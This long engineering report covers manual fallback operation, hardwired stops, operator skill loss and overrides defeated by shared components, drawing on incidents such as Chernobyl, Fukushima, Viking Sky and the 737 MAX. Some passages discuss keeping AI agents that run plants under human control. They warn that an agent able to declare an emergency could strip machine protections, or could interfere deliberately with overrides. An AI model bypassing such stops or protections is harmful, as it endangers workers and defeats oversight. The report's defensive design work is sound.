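On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. Briggs (2019) reports in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that the attack affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries and stopped production lines at some of the company's 170 plants. The company shut down its network and refused to pay.

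Norsk Hydro's potlines, the rows of cells that produce molten aluminium, have to run 24 hours a day, so they could not stop while the computers were down. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Norsk Hydro ransomware attack is severe but all too common* (2019), the company switched them to manual mode. Two days after the attack, Hydro said its primary metal business was producing normally, with more manual work, and its energy, bauxite and alumina operations were also normal.

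The extrusion business, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, did much worse, running at about half its normal capacity at that point. It was running at 60 percent the following Monday, and most of it was at 70 to 80 percent a day later, though the building systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. By 5 April the extrusion business was close to normal but still relied on workarounds that differed from plant to plant (Claims Journal, 2019). Hydro put the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time.

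The difference probably comes from how much each business depended on information. A potline does much the same thing every day, while an extrusion plant makes different parts for each customer. Without the order system, the extrusion staff had to search paper files to learn what to make. Briggs describes employees working with pen and paper, and retired colleagues who knew the old paper system volunteering to come back. The company had those volunteers in 2019, but a plant whose last such employee retired ten years ago might not.

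Briggs wrote for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, and Norsk Hydro's own managers credit their emergency planning for how well it went. Much of the manual work was handling orders and invoices without computers, which is a different skill from holding a furnace at temperature. The potlines are better evidence for being able to run a facility by hand, but public accounts include little detail about what their operators did.

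In 2023, attackers took over the controller of a Pennsylvania water authority's booster station, which raises the pressure in a water main. Wastewater Digest's *Cybersecurity for collection systems* reports that operators switched the station to manual control.

### Designing for a day without automation

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has turned this approach into a method called cyber-informed engineering, which has twelve principles. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* sets out questions for engineers to ask at each stage of a system's life and leaves the step-by-step procedure to them.

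The method starts from the worst thing the equipment could do and assumes that an attacker has already defeated the security software. Engineers then look for a physical device that would prevent the damage and a way to keep the service running. Lampe and Gold recommend an exercise, "A Day Without Automation", in which engineers work out what would happen without the automatic system, or without the people and materials it depends on. They also recommend hand-off-auto control on the outputs, written procedures, alarms that staff can see at the equipment, and regular practice. The manual mode should need as few people as possible, because extra staff may be hard to find in an emergency.

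Supporters of manual operation prefer running at reduced output to shutting down, partly because a shutdown may be what the attacker wanted. This differs in emphasis from the case for the hardwired stop, though a plant can have both. The reduced mode needs its own tested limits, or staff may create a new hazard by improvising.

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) applies the method to an imaginary pump station that a utility wants to control through a cloud service. Although the security of the software and the cloud provider looks excellent, an attacker who did get in could turn the pumps on and off rapidly until they broke, and repairs would take 18 months. The proposed defence is a timer relay with no network connection, which can hold a pump off for a fixed period after each stop, whatever command the cloud service sends.

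If the cloud service fails, the imaginary utility goes back to manual operation. A contract supplies enough staff for up to two weeks, after which the utility would need emergency staffing. The limit is short because manual operation takes so many people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or sickness. Keeping one person at each of ten pump stations at all times would take about 42 people, and few utilities have that many trained people on standby.

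The slides also cover the chlorinator, which adds disinfectant to the water and which staff have always operated by hand. Once it is automatic, nobody needs to look at the chemical tank, so staff might not notice that the tank is empty if the screen shows it as full.

Some utilities have started preparing to operate by hand. One has identified the procedures and resources it would need, according to American Public Works Association (APWA) slides headed "Recover the Lost Art of Manual Operations." Having this plan doesn't establish whether the staff could carry it out.

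### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the main objection to this approach in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator spends most shifts watching a working system and gets little practice at controlling it. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and controlling the system then takes more skill than it does in normal operation.

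Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually. Their successors never had that chance, so a manual takeover that works in the first few years may not work in the twentieth year. The best automation may need the most spending on operator training, because it fails so rarely.

Recent evidence on skill loss comes mainly from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors were experienced and still working every day. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

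People also tend to accept suggestions from an automated aid, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

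An older experiment more closely resembles control-room work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, and gave some of them a computer that warned of events. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. Students with the computer responded to 59 percent of the events it missed, while those without it responded to 97 percent of the same events. An independent gauge beside the heated tank therefore helps only if someone has a reason to read it, such as an hourly log entry.

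Some manual skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that plant operators will remember how to turn a valve but may struggle to judge when to turn it and how far.

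None of these experiments took place in a chemical plant or a data centre. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the loss of manual skills as a risk of AI in industrial control, but they cite no study that measures it there. The evidence from other fields is consistent enough that plant managers should expect some loss, but they can only guess how much.

### One failure in ten

Engineers usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. The earlier calculations for the tank's stop button used the same figure. In its 2001 handbook on layer of protection analysis, the Center for Chemical Process Safety set out conditions for using it. The alarm must be clear and reliable, the action must be simple and written down, and the operator must have training and enough time. Whatever caused the emergency must not also have disabled the alarm. If the operator has only ten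 minutes to respond, the handbook gives a range from one failure in ten to certain failure.

Time matters most when operators are working out what is wrong. Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability, written for the NRC in 1983, gives nominal probabilities that a nuclear control room crew has not yet correctly diagnosed an abnormal event.

| Time since the first clear signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
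|---|---|
| 1 minute | Almost certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

These numbers come largely from expert judgement, and they apply to trained crews with working instruments. They help explain why German designers had to allow operators 30 minutes. Under the NRC's criterion that manual actions be feasible and reliable, each plant needs the same kind of check.

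A steam valve stuck wide open warms the contents of the heated tank by 2 °C a minute. If an alarm sounds at 90 °C and damage begins at 110 °C, the operator has ten minutes to stop the heating. Suppose noticing the alarm takes one minute, finding the cause four, walking to the tank three and closing the handwheel one, and the hot jacket then keeps warming the tank for another two. The total is 11 minutes, so damage begins before the heating stops, even though the operator made no mistake. An alarm at 86 °C would give 12 minutes, but the agent is allowed to run the tank at 85 °C, so there would be many false alarms. A switch in the control room would save the three-minute walk.

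Running a process by hand for days is a different task from answering one alarm. Before the AI, operators at the ENEOS plant adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or about 192 adjustments a day. If they slipped once in every 1,000 adjustments, they would make a mistake about every five days. Most slips do little harm if the operator sees the effect and corrects it, and the automatic trips should stay in service to catch the others.

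### Reluctance to stop

Even a skilled operator may wait too long. On 6 July 1988, an explosion set fire to the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms connected to it by pipeline, Tartan and Claymore, kept producing while it burned. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that Claymore's manager had been reluctant to take responsibility for shutting down oil production, which continued for about an hour. The equipment for stopping worked, but the manager, who could see the fire, wanted approval from shore.

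Fear of blame can delay a shutdown. In the earlier example of a $20,000 batch and a possible $200,000 accident, an operator who expects a reprimand for a false alarm might treat the lost batch as though it cost $60,000. That raises the threshold for a shutdown from 10 to 30 percent. If suspicion doubles every five minutes, the operator stops the tank about eight minutes later than the company would want.

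Many companies respond with stop-work authority, a written rule that anyone may stop a job they believe is unsafe without punishment. Toyota's assembly lines use a gentler version, in which a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area. It is hard to find good evidence that such rules make people stop dangerous equipment sooner, because companies seldom record when someone considered stopping and did not. Counting unnecessary stops is a useful check, because a plant that has had none for years probably has operators who wait until they are certain a stop is needed.

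### Practice and its limits

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, and to use a simulator where that was impossible. Scheduled manual running also tests the switches and gauges. It costs money, because the AI runs the plant more cheaply, and it adds some risk. A quiet afternoon with an engineer present is a sensible time to begin.

The research on practice is encouraging, though little of it comes from real plants. Kluge and Frank (2014) trained people to run a simulated process plant and found that refresher sessions helped them keep the skill. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 53 studies and found that skills declined more the longer they went unused, by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, which fits the results from the airline pilots. A yearly drill may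 therefore be too infrequent for the diagnostic parts of the job.

A useful drill has a time limit and a standard for success. For example, the crew must hold the tank within 3 °C of its target within 15 minutes of losing the agent and its screens. Night crews should take part too. Proving that crews are good enough takes many drills. Crews that failed one time in ten would still pass 28 drills in a row about 5.2 percent of the time (0.9²⁸ = 0.052), so it takes 29 straight successes to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in ten. One crew drilling every three months would need more than seven years, while five crews could do it together in about a year and a half if their results can be pooled. Drills are still worth holding because they reveal missing keys, wrong procedures and slow walks much sooner than that.

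Some processes are beyond any amount of practice. Suppose a small deviation grows by itself, doubling every d seconds, and the operator corrects it in proportion to what the gauge shows. If the total delay between reading the gauge and the correction taking effect is τ, control theory gives a simple limit for the most basic unstable process. The operator can hold it steady only if

d > 0.69 × τ.

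With a delay of 30 seconds, the deviation must take longer than about 21 seconds to double, and a real operator would want it to take several times that long.

| Task | Typical time scale | Can people do it by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a town's water tank filled | Hours | Yes, with enough staff |
| Adjusting the ENEOS distillation column | About 15 minutes | Yes, and operators did so for years |
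| Closing breakers after a blackout | Minutes to hours | Yes, if crews can reach them |
| Matching coolant flow to the load on AI chips | Seconds | No, but staff can set a high fixed flow |
| Stopping a turbine that has suddenly lost its load | Seconds | No |
| Disconnecting a short circuit on a power line | About a tenth of a second | No |

The turbine and the power line need automatic protection that stays on during any takeover. Running the cooling pumps at a high fixed speed wastes electricity, but it protects the chips without requiring an operator to react quickly. The pumps have to reach that speed before the load rises, since a data hall that loses its cooling can overheat within minutes.

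## When stopping is itself dangerous

An unblockable stop protects people only if the equipment is safer once it has stopped. The heated tank is safer because it cools without steam. But a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, a ship without engines drifts, and a data hall without cooling overheats. Supporters of fallback control and manual operation use such cases to argue against the hardwired stop. Official investigations describe shutdowns and fail-safe closures that made an accident worse, but also a fire that spread while people struggled to switch the equipment off.

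### Chernobyl's shutdown button

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drives the control rods into the core. Within seconds the reactor's power surged and destroyed it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

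Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. On a shutdown command, the rod moved down and the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel, which sped up the chain reaction there before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. At a steady speed of about 0.4 metres a second, the graphite would have taken roughly three seconds to displace the water.

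This effect is small when many rods are already partly inserted, since they start absorbing more neutrons as soon as they move. But the crew was running a test at low power, and xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To keep the reactor going, they had withdrawn almost all the rods, leaving the equivalent of about 8 in the core when the required minimum was 15. The upper and lower halves of the core also behaved almost like separate reactors, so absorbers entering at the top did little to restrain the bottom. According to Soviet calculations, power increased several tens of times in about five seconds. Fuel channels burst, and the rods jammed halfway down.

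The IAEA's advisers are not certain what started the surge. Coolant flow was falling, which left more steam in the core, and steam also sped up the reaction in this reactor. One Soviet institute compared 13 explanations with the plant's recordings and found that only the rod effect was consistent with them.

Chernobyl is weak evidence against manual buttons in particular, because an automatic trip would have inserted the same rods. The crew had blocked an automatic trip that would have acted when the turbine shut off, 36 seconds before the operator pressed the button. According to the advisers, that trip might just have destroyed the reactor sooner.

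A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, concluded that from about 00:30 the shutdown system probably could not have been used without damaging the core. The reactor ran in that condition for another 53 minutes. Engineers had discovered the rod effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer had told other plants that he would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but he never did. The computer that calculated how many rods remained in the core stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

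Engineers therefore have to establish the operating conditions from which a stop works and keep the equipment within them. An AI agent that searches for savings may find an efficient operating point from which nobody has tested the stop. The agent's limits should exclude such points even when every temperature and pressure looks normal.

### The condenser valves at Fukushima

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers to cool the reactor in an emergency. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed and ran back by gravity, so the system needed no pump. But its pipes carried reactor steam outside the containment, and a broken pipe would have released radioactive steam. Designers therefore added a circuit that signaled the valves to close if it detected a break or lost power.

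On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the loss of power should have shut two of the four valves in each condenser's pipes. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that these valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work after that. TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded that the valves had not shut fully, because one tank had gone from 80 to 65 percent full and an inspection found no leak. Both accounts are plausible, since the valves' electric motors could have lost power before they finished closing them.

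The automatic closure was one obstacle. Another was a valve that operators had been opening and shutting to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, which was shut when the tsunami arrived. After some battery power returned, they opened the valves they could control at 6:18 p.m. and saw steam, but shut one again seven minutes later because they feared the tank was running dry. The fuel began to melt that evening. A working condenser would probably have given the crew several more hours, after which someone would have had to refill the tanks.

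The valves were designed to shut when power failed, which was right for a broken pipe but wrong for a reactor with no other cooling. The circuit treated loss of power as a break, although power can fail while the pipe is intact. A different design could have left the valves where they were when power failed and shut them only when a leak was measured. That design also carries a risk, because an earthquake can break a pipe and cut the power at the same time. Whichever position the designers chose, a person needed some way to reverse it, but the two valves that shut automatically were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them.

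### Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky was carrying 1,374 people through a storm in Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast. Four diesel generators powered its electric propulsion motors. One was out of service, and the other three had too little lubricating oil in their tanks. As the ship rolled, the suction pipes drew in air, oil pressure dropped, and the protection systems shut the engines down.

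The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) reports that two of the ship's generators stopped at 13:45. The crew restarted one at 13:56, but less than three minutes later it and the only other running generator stopped, and the ship lost propulsion and steering. Both anchors dragged. It took 39 minutes to get enough power to both propulsion motors, by which time the ship was about one ship's length from running aground. At its average drift of 4 knots, the 228-metre ship would have covered its own length in under two minutes. The first helicopter arrived 25 minutes after power returned.

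Each engine's trip had a four-second delay so that brief dips in pressure would not stop the engine. That delay makes sense for protecting an engine, but it is the same wherever the ship is. The situation got worse when the ship slowed to below 6 knots after the first shutdowns, because its stabilisers automatically retracted and it rolled more heavily.

The shutdowns were also hard to undo. The engineers took about 14 minutes to start adding oil, and in that time they tried to restart engines that still had an active low-pressure alarm. Once the pressure was back, they had to reset each alarm at the engine and then in the control room before starting the engine, and several attempts failed because they did this in the wrong order. About 1,000 alarms had sounded in the first ten seconds. The crew had practised blackouts, but never one without a standby generator.

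It is unclear whether overriding the oil trips would have saved the ship. An engine running without oil can ruin its bearings in minutes, and no reset will then restart it. But the suction pipes were probably exposed only for moments at a time, and the owner could have repaired a worn engine later. Filling the tanks would have been a much better remedy, since the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that the accident would probably not have happened if the oil had been at the engine maker's highest recommended level.

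The investigators also argued that the ship should not have sailed with one generator missing. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* disputes this and mainly blames the low oil in all four tanks. The regulator has a point about the blackout itself, since a fourth engine with equally low oil could have tripped in the same waves. The protective trips turned a common-cause failure into a blackout.

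Once the ship was moving again, its propellers sometimes came out of the water and raced, so the crew improvised to keep propulsion running. The chief engineer controlled the motors manually to avoid overspeed trips, and an electrician stood ready to reset any that occurred.

### Cutting the power to a data centre

Many data centres have an emergency power-off button near the exit that cuts power to the computers and often to their cooling. It protects firefighters and anyone receiving an electric shock. Operators worry that a visitor might mistake it for the door release, or a technician might trip it during maintenance, and stop every machine in the room. Operators seldom have to disclose such accidents, so outsiders don't know how common they are. The button can also be misused deliberately, as in April 2007, when a contractor broke the glass over one at California's grid operator and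 shut down much of its data centre.

A cover and a clear label prevent many accidental presses of a remote shutoff button. The US National Electrical Code lets some critical computer rooms omit the button if they have an approved procedure for cutting power and airflow, qualified staff always available to advise the emergency services, smoke detection and a fire suppression system.

The fire at OVHcloud's Strasbourg site on 10 March 2021 shows why those conditions matter. The French cloud company had smoke detection and staff on site, but no automatic fire suppression and no quick way to cut all the power. This timeline comes from the official French investigation, BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022).

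| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | A fire alarm sounds, and staff soon find thick smoke in a power room |
| 00:58–00:59 | Firefighters arrive, see electric arcs and ask for the power to be cut |
| 01:13 | OVH staff shut off backup power in the burning building |
| 01:28 | They do the same in three neighbouring buildings |
| 01:50 | The grid company disconnects the site from a substation upstream |
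| 02:00 | The whole building is on fire |
| 02:14 | The building still has live circuits |
| About 02:30 | Investigators consider the site electrically safe |

The power cut came about an hour and a half after it was requested. The site's own high-voltage substations were too close to the fire to use safely, and the grid company's team had to travel to the site before it arranged the cut upstream. The fire destroyed one building and part of another and took about 3.6 million websites offline, but nobody was hurt.

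A simple equation shows why one switch was not enough. Let G, D and U be 1 while the grid, the diesel generators and the batteries respectively can supply the building. With + again meaning "or", its circuits are live when

W = G + D + U

equals 1. Unlike the contacts in the heated tank's stop circuit, a data centre's power sources are in parallel, so a stop has to remove all of them. Cutting only the grid would have made the generators start automatically, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. The batteries then lasted about another 20 minutes.

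Cutting the power sooner might not have saved the building. Detectors on every floor had picked up smoke within 15 minutes, and outside air could flow freely through the structure. BEA-RI also blames the lack of automatic suppression and a weak water supply, which improved only when a fireboat arrived at about 3:00. But firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water while the circuits were live, so the delay made them lose time when the fire was smaller.

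OVH (2022) replied to the investigators that cutting a data centre's power affects thousands of customers. It introduced faster emergency procedures and began work on remote switches for separate zones. With separate zones, an accidental press stops fewer computers, and a fire crew can cut power where it is working without shutting down the whole site. The zones have to match the fire barriers and the wiring, or crews may find live cables in a zone they thought had no power.

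### Machines that must keep running

Some equipment is designed to keep running in an emergency even if that destroys it. An electric fire pump is the clearest example, because a ruined motor costs much less than a burnt building. The American fire pump standard, NFPA 20, requires a lever on the controller that closes the motor's main contacts mechanically. The lever works without the electrical control circuits or the pressure switch that normally starts the pump, so the automated controls cannot prevent an operator from starting it. The operator can also latch the lever in place to keep the pump running.

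A fire pump's motor keeps running through a moderate overload that would shut off an ordinary motor. Its circuit breaker still protects against a short circuit, but NFPA 20 requires the breaker to tolerate the heavy current of a stalled motor for 8 to 20 seconds.

NRC guidance limits the automatic shutdowns, or trips, that can stop a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generators during an accident. Two can act outright: overspeed, and a difference between the currents at the two ends of the generator's windings, which indicates an internal short circuit. Other trips, such as low oil pressure, must either require at least two independent measurements to agree or be bypassed during the accident, with an alarm and enough time for an operator to respond. These other trips can stay active during routine tests, when there is no emergency to justify damaging the generator.

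SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires ships' engines to shut down automatically after failures that could quickly cause serious damage or an explosion, such as a loss of lubricating oil, but lets national authorities permit an override. On ships with unattended engine rooms, any override of the main engines' shutdown must be hard to operate by accident, and a visible signal must show when it is on. On newer ships, the control system must also warn the officer on the bridge before an automatic slowdown or shutdown and allow time to intervene, unless the engine would soon fail completely.

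| Equipment | Faults it may run through in an emergency | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric fire pump | Failed control circuit, moderate overload | Short circuit, stalled motor, a person |
| Nuclear emergency generator | Low oil pressure and most other engine faults | Overspeed, internal short circuit, a person |
| Ship's main engine with a permitted override | Faults the override covers | Faults it does not cover, typically overspeed, and a person |

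The remaining trips mostly cover faults that would destroy the machine within seconds, so stopping it loses little useful running time and may prevent flying metal or a fire. A low-oil trip is different because the engine might run for some minutes before failing, and keeping it running that long can matter more than saving it.

On Viking Sky, a four-second delay left the captain no time to make that choice. One generator had given a low-pressure alarm and shed load at 13:37, eight minutes before the first shutdown. The alarm cleared within a minute, and the engineer on watch took no further action. An override would have helped only if the crew had trusted the warning and people on board had already decided when to use the override.

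These arrangements are bypasses, so the earlier rules on permission and indication apply. But an emergency leaves no time for a written permit, so designers have to set the conditions for a bypass beforehand. An AI agent should not be able to declare the emergency itself, because it could then remove a machine's protection to keep a process running.

### Choosing the safe state

The first step is to list the hazards and the safe position of each final element for each one, which shows where they conflict. In a data hall, for instance, a fire may require the fans to stop so that they don't feed it or spread smoke, while hot computers require the fans to keep running. In September 2017, an accidental release of fire-suppression gas at a Microsoft data centre in Europe shut down the air handlers, as intended. The computers kept running, and some overheated and shut themselves down.

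When two hazards require opposite positions, designers need a measurement that distinguishes the hazards, or a sequence that makes both positions safe. For example, cooling fans can stop safely if the computers stop first. Suppose that after cooling fails, the room takes five minutes to become too hot, and shutting the computers down properly takes four. The shutdown must begin within one minute. If people need three minutes to decide, either the shutdown must start automatically or the room needs more stored cooling.

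A hardwired timer can keep a staged stop of this kind from depending on software, which the hardwired stop was meant to avoid. The operator presses the button, the software gets four minutes to save work and shut down the computers, and the timer then cuts the power whether or not the software has finished. Category 1 stops on machines use the same idea over a few seconds. Four minutes is far too long for a person receiving a shock, so the room also needs an immediate cut-off for the equipment that person is touching.

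Each trip should also carry a label stating whether it protects people or equipment. A trip that protects people should act unconditionally in the direction that keeps them safe, but one that only protects a pump can allow an override when people depend on the pump. The distinction is sometimes unclear, because an engine without oil can explode as well as seize. Engineers should treat a trip as protecting people unless they can rule out such a danger.

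Facilities need a separate plan for withdrawing an AI agent's authority. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, notes that interrupting a robot partway through an action can create a new risk. He distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or hazard, since an action can be safe but no longer authorised. Each machine therefore needs an approved way to end what it is doing when its authority is withdrawn, which can differ from its response to immediate danger.

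| Machine | When the agent loses its authority | When a person is in immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Heated tank's steam valve | Ordinary control takes over with a preset target | The valve shuts |
| Coolant pump | Runs at a fixed high speed | Stops if the pump or its coolant is the danger; otherwise keeps running |
| Crane with a suspended load | Brakes hold the load until a person takes control | Brakes hold the load |
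| Robot moving a part | Finishes the move at low speed, or goes to an approved resting place | Stops at once |

Some plants already have part of this. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the standard operating states that PackML defines for packaging machines and ISA-88 for batch processes, and the positions valves take when they lose power. Engineers still have to check that these cover everything the agent can start. He recommends withdrawing the agent's authority at random points during tests, comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the equipment.

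Testing a stop at random moments can miss a short dangerous interval. If a robot's task takes 60 seconds and stopping it is dangerous during only 3 of them, each test has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting that interval. It takes 59 tests to have a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once, since the chance of missing it every time is then 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048. Engineers should also test the moments they suspect, such as when a gripper is opening or a pump is changing speed. They should run dangerous tests on a simulator or with harmless materials.

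### Deciding for one facility

Much of the disagreement about hardwired stops arises because people have different equipment in mind. If one action is safe for every serious hazard, as shutting off the steam is for the heated tank, the facility should have an unconditional button for it. Such an action is close to KTA's idea of an unambiguously safety-directed action. Where none exists, each button should cover a smaller area or a single hazard, so that pressing it has a predictable result.

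For property damage, a rough calculation can help. Suppose people need a stop n times a year and press it by mistake m times a year. Each stop causes a loss C, and each needed stop prevents a loss H. The button pays for itself when

n × (H − C) > m × C.

If a data hall needs a full power cut once in 50 years, suffers an accidental one every 10 years, and each shutdown costs $1 million, then m is five times n, and the button must prevent more than $6 million of damage each time it is needed. If zoning cuts the cost of an accidental press to $100,000 while a real emergency still shuts down the whole hall, that threshold drops to $1.5 million. A better cover on the button also lowers the threshold by reducing m. Where a person could be crushed or electrocuted, the facility needs the stop regardless of this calculation, and the law often requires it.

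The strongest evidence would come from measuring, at the facility, how long the equipment can stay off before harm results and how long the crew needs to restart it or start a substitute. Viking Sky's crew needed 39 minutes and had about two minutes to spare, in a blackout they had never practised. In a data hall, the rooms might overheat in 5 minutes while staff need 20 to restore cooling. That hall could still keep its power cut-off for fires, because computers without power stop producing heat, but a single button should not be able to stop the cooling while the computers run.

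Crews should measure both times by day and at night, starting from the operating conditions the AI agent uses. If the agent has moved the plant closer to its limits to save energy, the stopped equipment may have less time than it did in the engineers' last test.

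## Overrides that depended on the system they were meant to override

Even where stopping is safe, an override is useful only if it still works after the automation has gone wrong. Engineers usually check this on a drawing that shows the override and the controller as separate boxes with separate lines to the equipment. The drawing may leave out a power supply, login server or sensor that both depend on. People in aviation, computing and industry have discovered such shared parts during emergencies. Ordinary faults defeated the overrides in the cases below, none of which involved an AI agent. An agent that interfered deliberately would make matters worse.

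### One path for the pilot and the fault

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

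The A330's sidestick has no mechanical link to the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Flight control computers read the pilot's input, combine it with measurements and move the elevators. The same computers enforce the limits on angle of attack that Airbus built into its airliners. On this flight, one of three units that supply air data had begun to send brief false values, including an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3.

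The computers had a filter for such errors. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either differed sharply from the middle value of all three sensors, they held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds, then took a fresh average without checking it against the third sensor. A second false value happened to arrive at exactly that moment, so the computers used

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 = 26.45 degrees.

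An aircraft at that angle would be stalling. The computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, 4 for stall protection and 6 for a separate correction that applies at high speed. ATSB concluded from Airbus's simulations that the captain's sidestick had no influence on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. In a second, milder dive less than three minutes later, it had no influence for about 2.8 seconds. "I was basically a passenger at that point," the captain told AIN (2017), an aviation news service.

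The same flight control computers carried both the captain's command and the false one. The aircraft had three primary computers, but the one that took over after the first dive used the same algorithm. It made the same mistake even though two of the three air-data units were correct throughout.

The pilots recovered from both dives, and the ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely. Near the ground, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, long enough for the computers to reject a false value. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after this flight, the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB's *Safety issue* records that by November 2009 Qantas's A330s had an interim version without the 1.2-second hold.

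Flight 72 is therefore weak evidence against flight computers in general, which have probably prevented many stalls. It does show that a command sent through a controller can be held up for as long as that controller's worst delay. A two-second delay hardly matters for a tank that warms by 2 °C a minute, but a laboratory robot can hit someone in much less time.

### A switch that removed too much

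The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that stopped the automation but left the pilots with too little control to fly the aircraft. Software called MCAS could push the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, according to the Indonesian investigation quoted by AirInsight. False readings from that sensor led to two crashes. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 killed 189 people, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 157, according to Africanews (2022).

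Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could move the stabiliser with thumb switches on the control column, which ran an electric motor, or by hand with a wheel beside each pilot's knee. The automated system MCAS used the same motor as the thumb switches. On the earlier 737NG, pilots could cut off only the autopilot's trim commands and keep their own electric trim, according to the aviation blog Satcom Guru (2018). On the MAX, the cutout switches disabled electric trim for both the pilots and the automation.

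The Ethiopian crew used those switches after MCAS acted twice. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that this interrupted MCAS but left only the hand wheel. About half a minute later, the cockpit recorder picked up what sounded like the pilots unfolding the wheel's handles. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that both pilots then strained at the wheel and remarked that it was not working.

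The wheel has to move the stabiliser against the force of the air. That force grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is about 85 percent greater at 340 knots, the 737's maximum operating speed, than at 250. FlightGlobal's *Ethiopian crew struggled with manual trim at overspeed* reports that the aircraft exceeded its speed limit, which may have made trimming harder. Pulling back on the column to hold the nose up also adds to the load. An older Boeing technique was to release the column for a moment, turn the wheel while the load was lower, and pull again. Pilots close to the ground with the nose already dropping would be reluctant to let go.

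The crew eventually switched the electric trim back on, probably because they could not turn the wheel, as Satcom Guru (2019) suggests. That also restored power to MCAS, which was still receiving the false reading and pushed the nose down again.

A few months earlier, on the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They used the switches to cut off the motor and flew on with the hand wheel, so the wheel would have passed a test in similar conditions.

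Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew's actions contributed. Boeing's procedure after the Lion Air crash told pilots to counter the nose-down movement with electric trim first, then cut off the motor if necessary and use the wheel, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. America's National Transportation Safety Board argues that following this procedure would have kept the forces controllable even after the cutout, according to AIN (2022). The board also criticises the Ethiopian investigators for not examining whether the crew understood the effect of speed.

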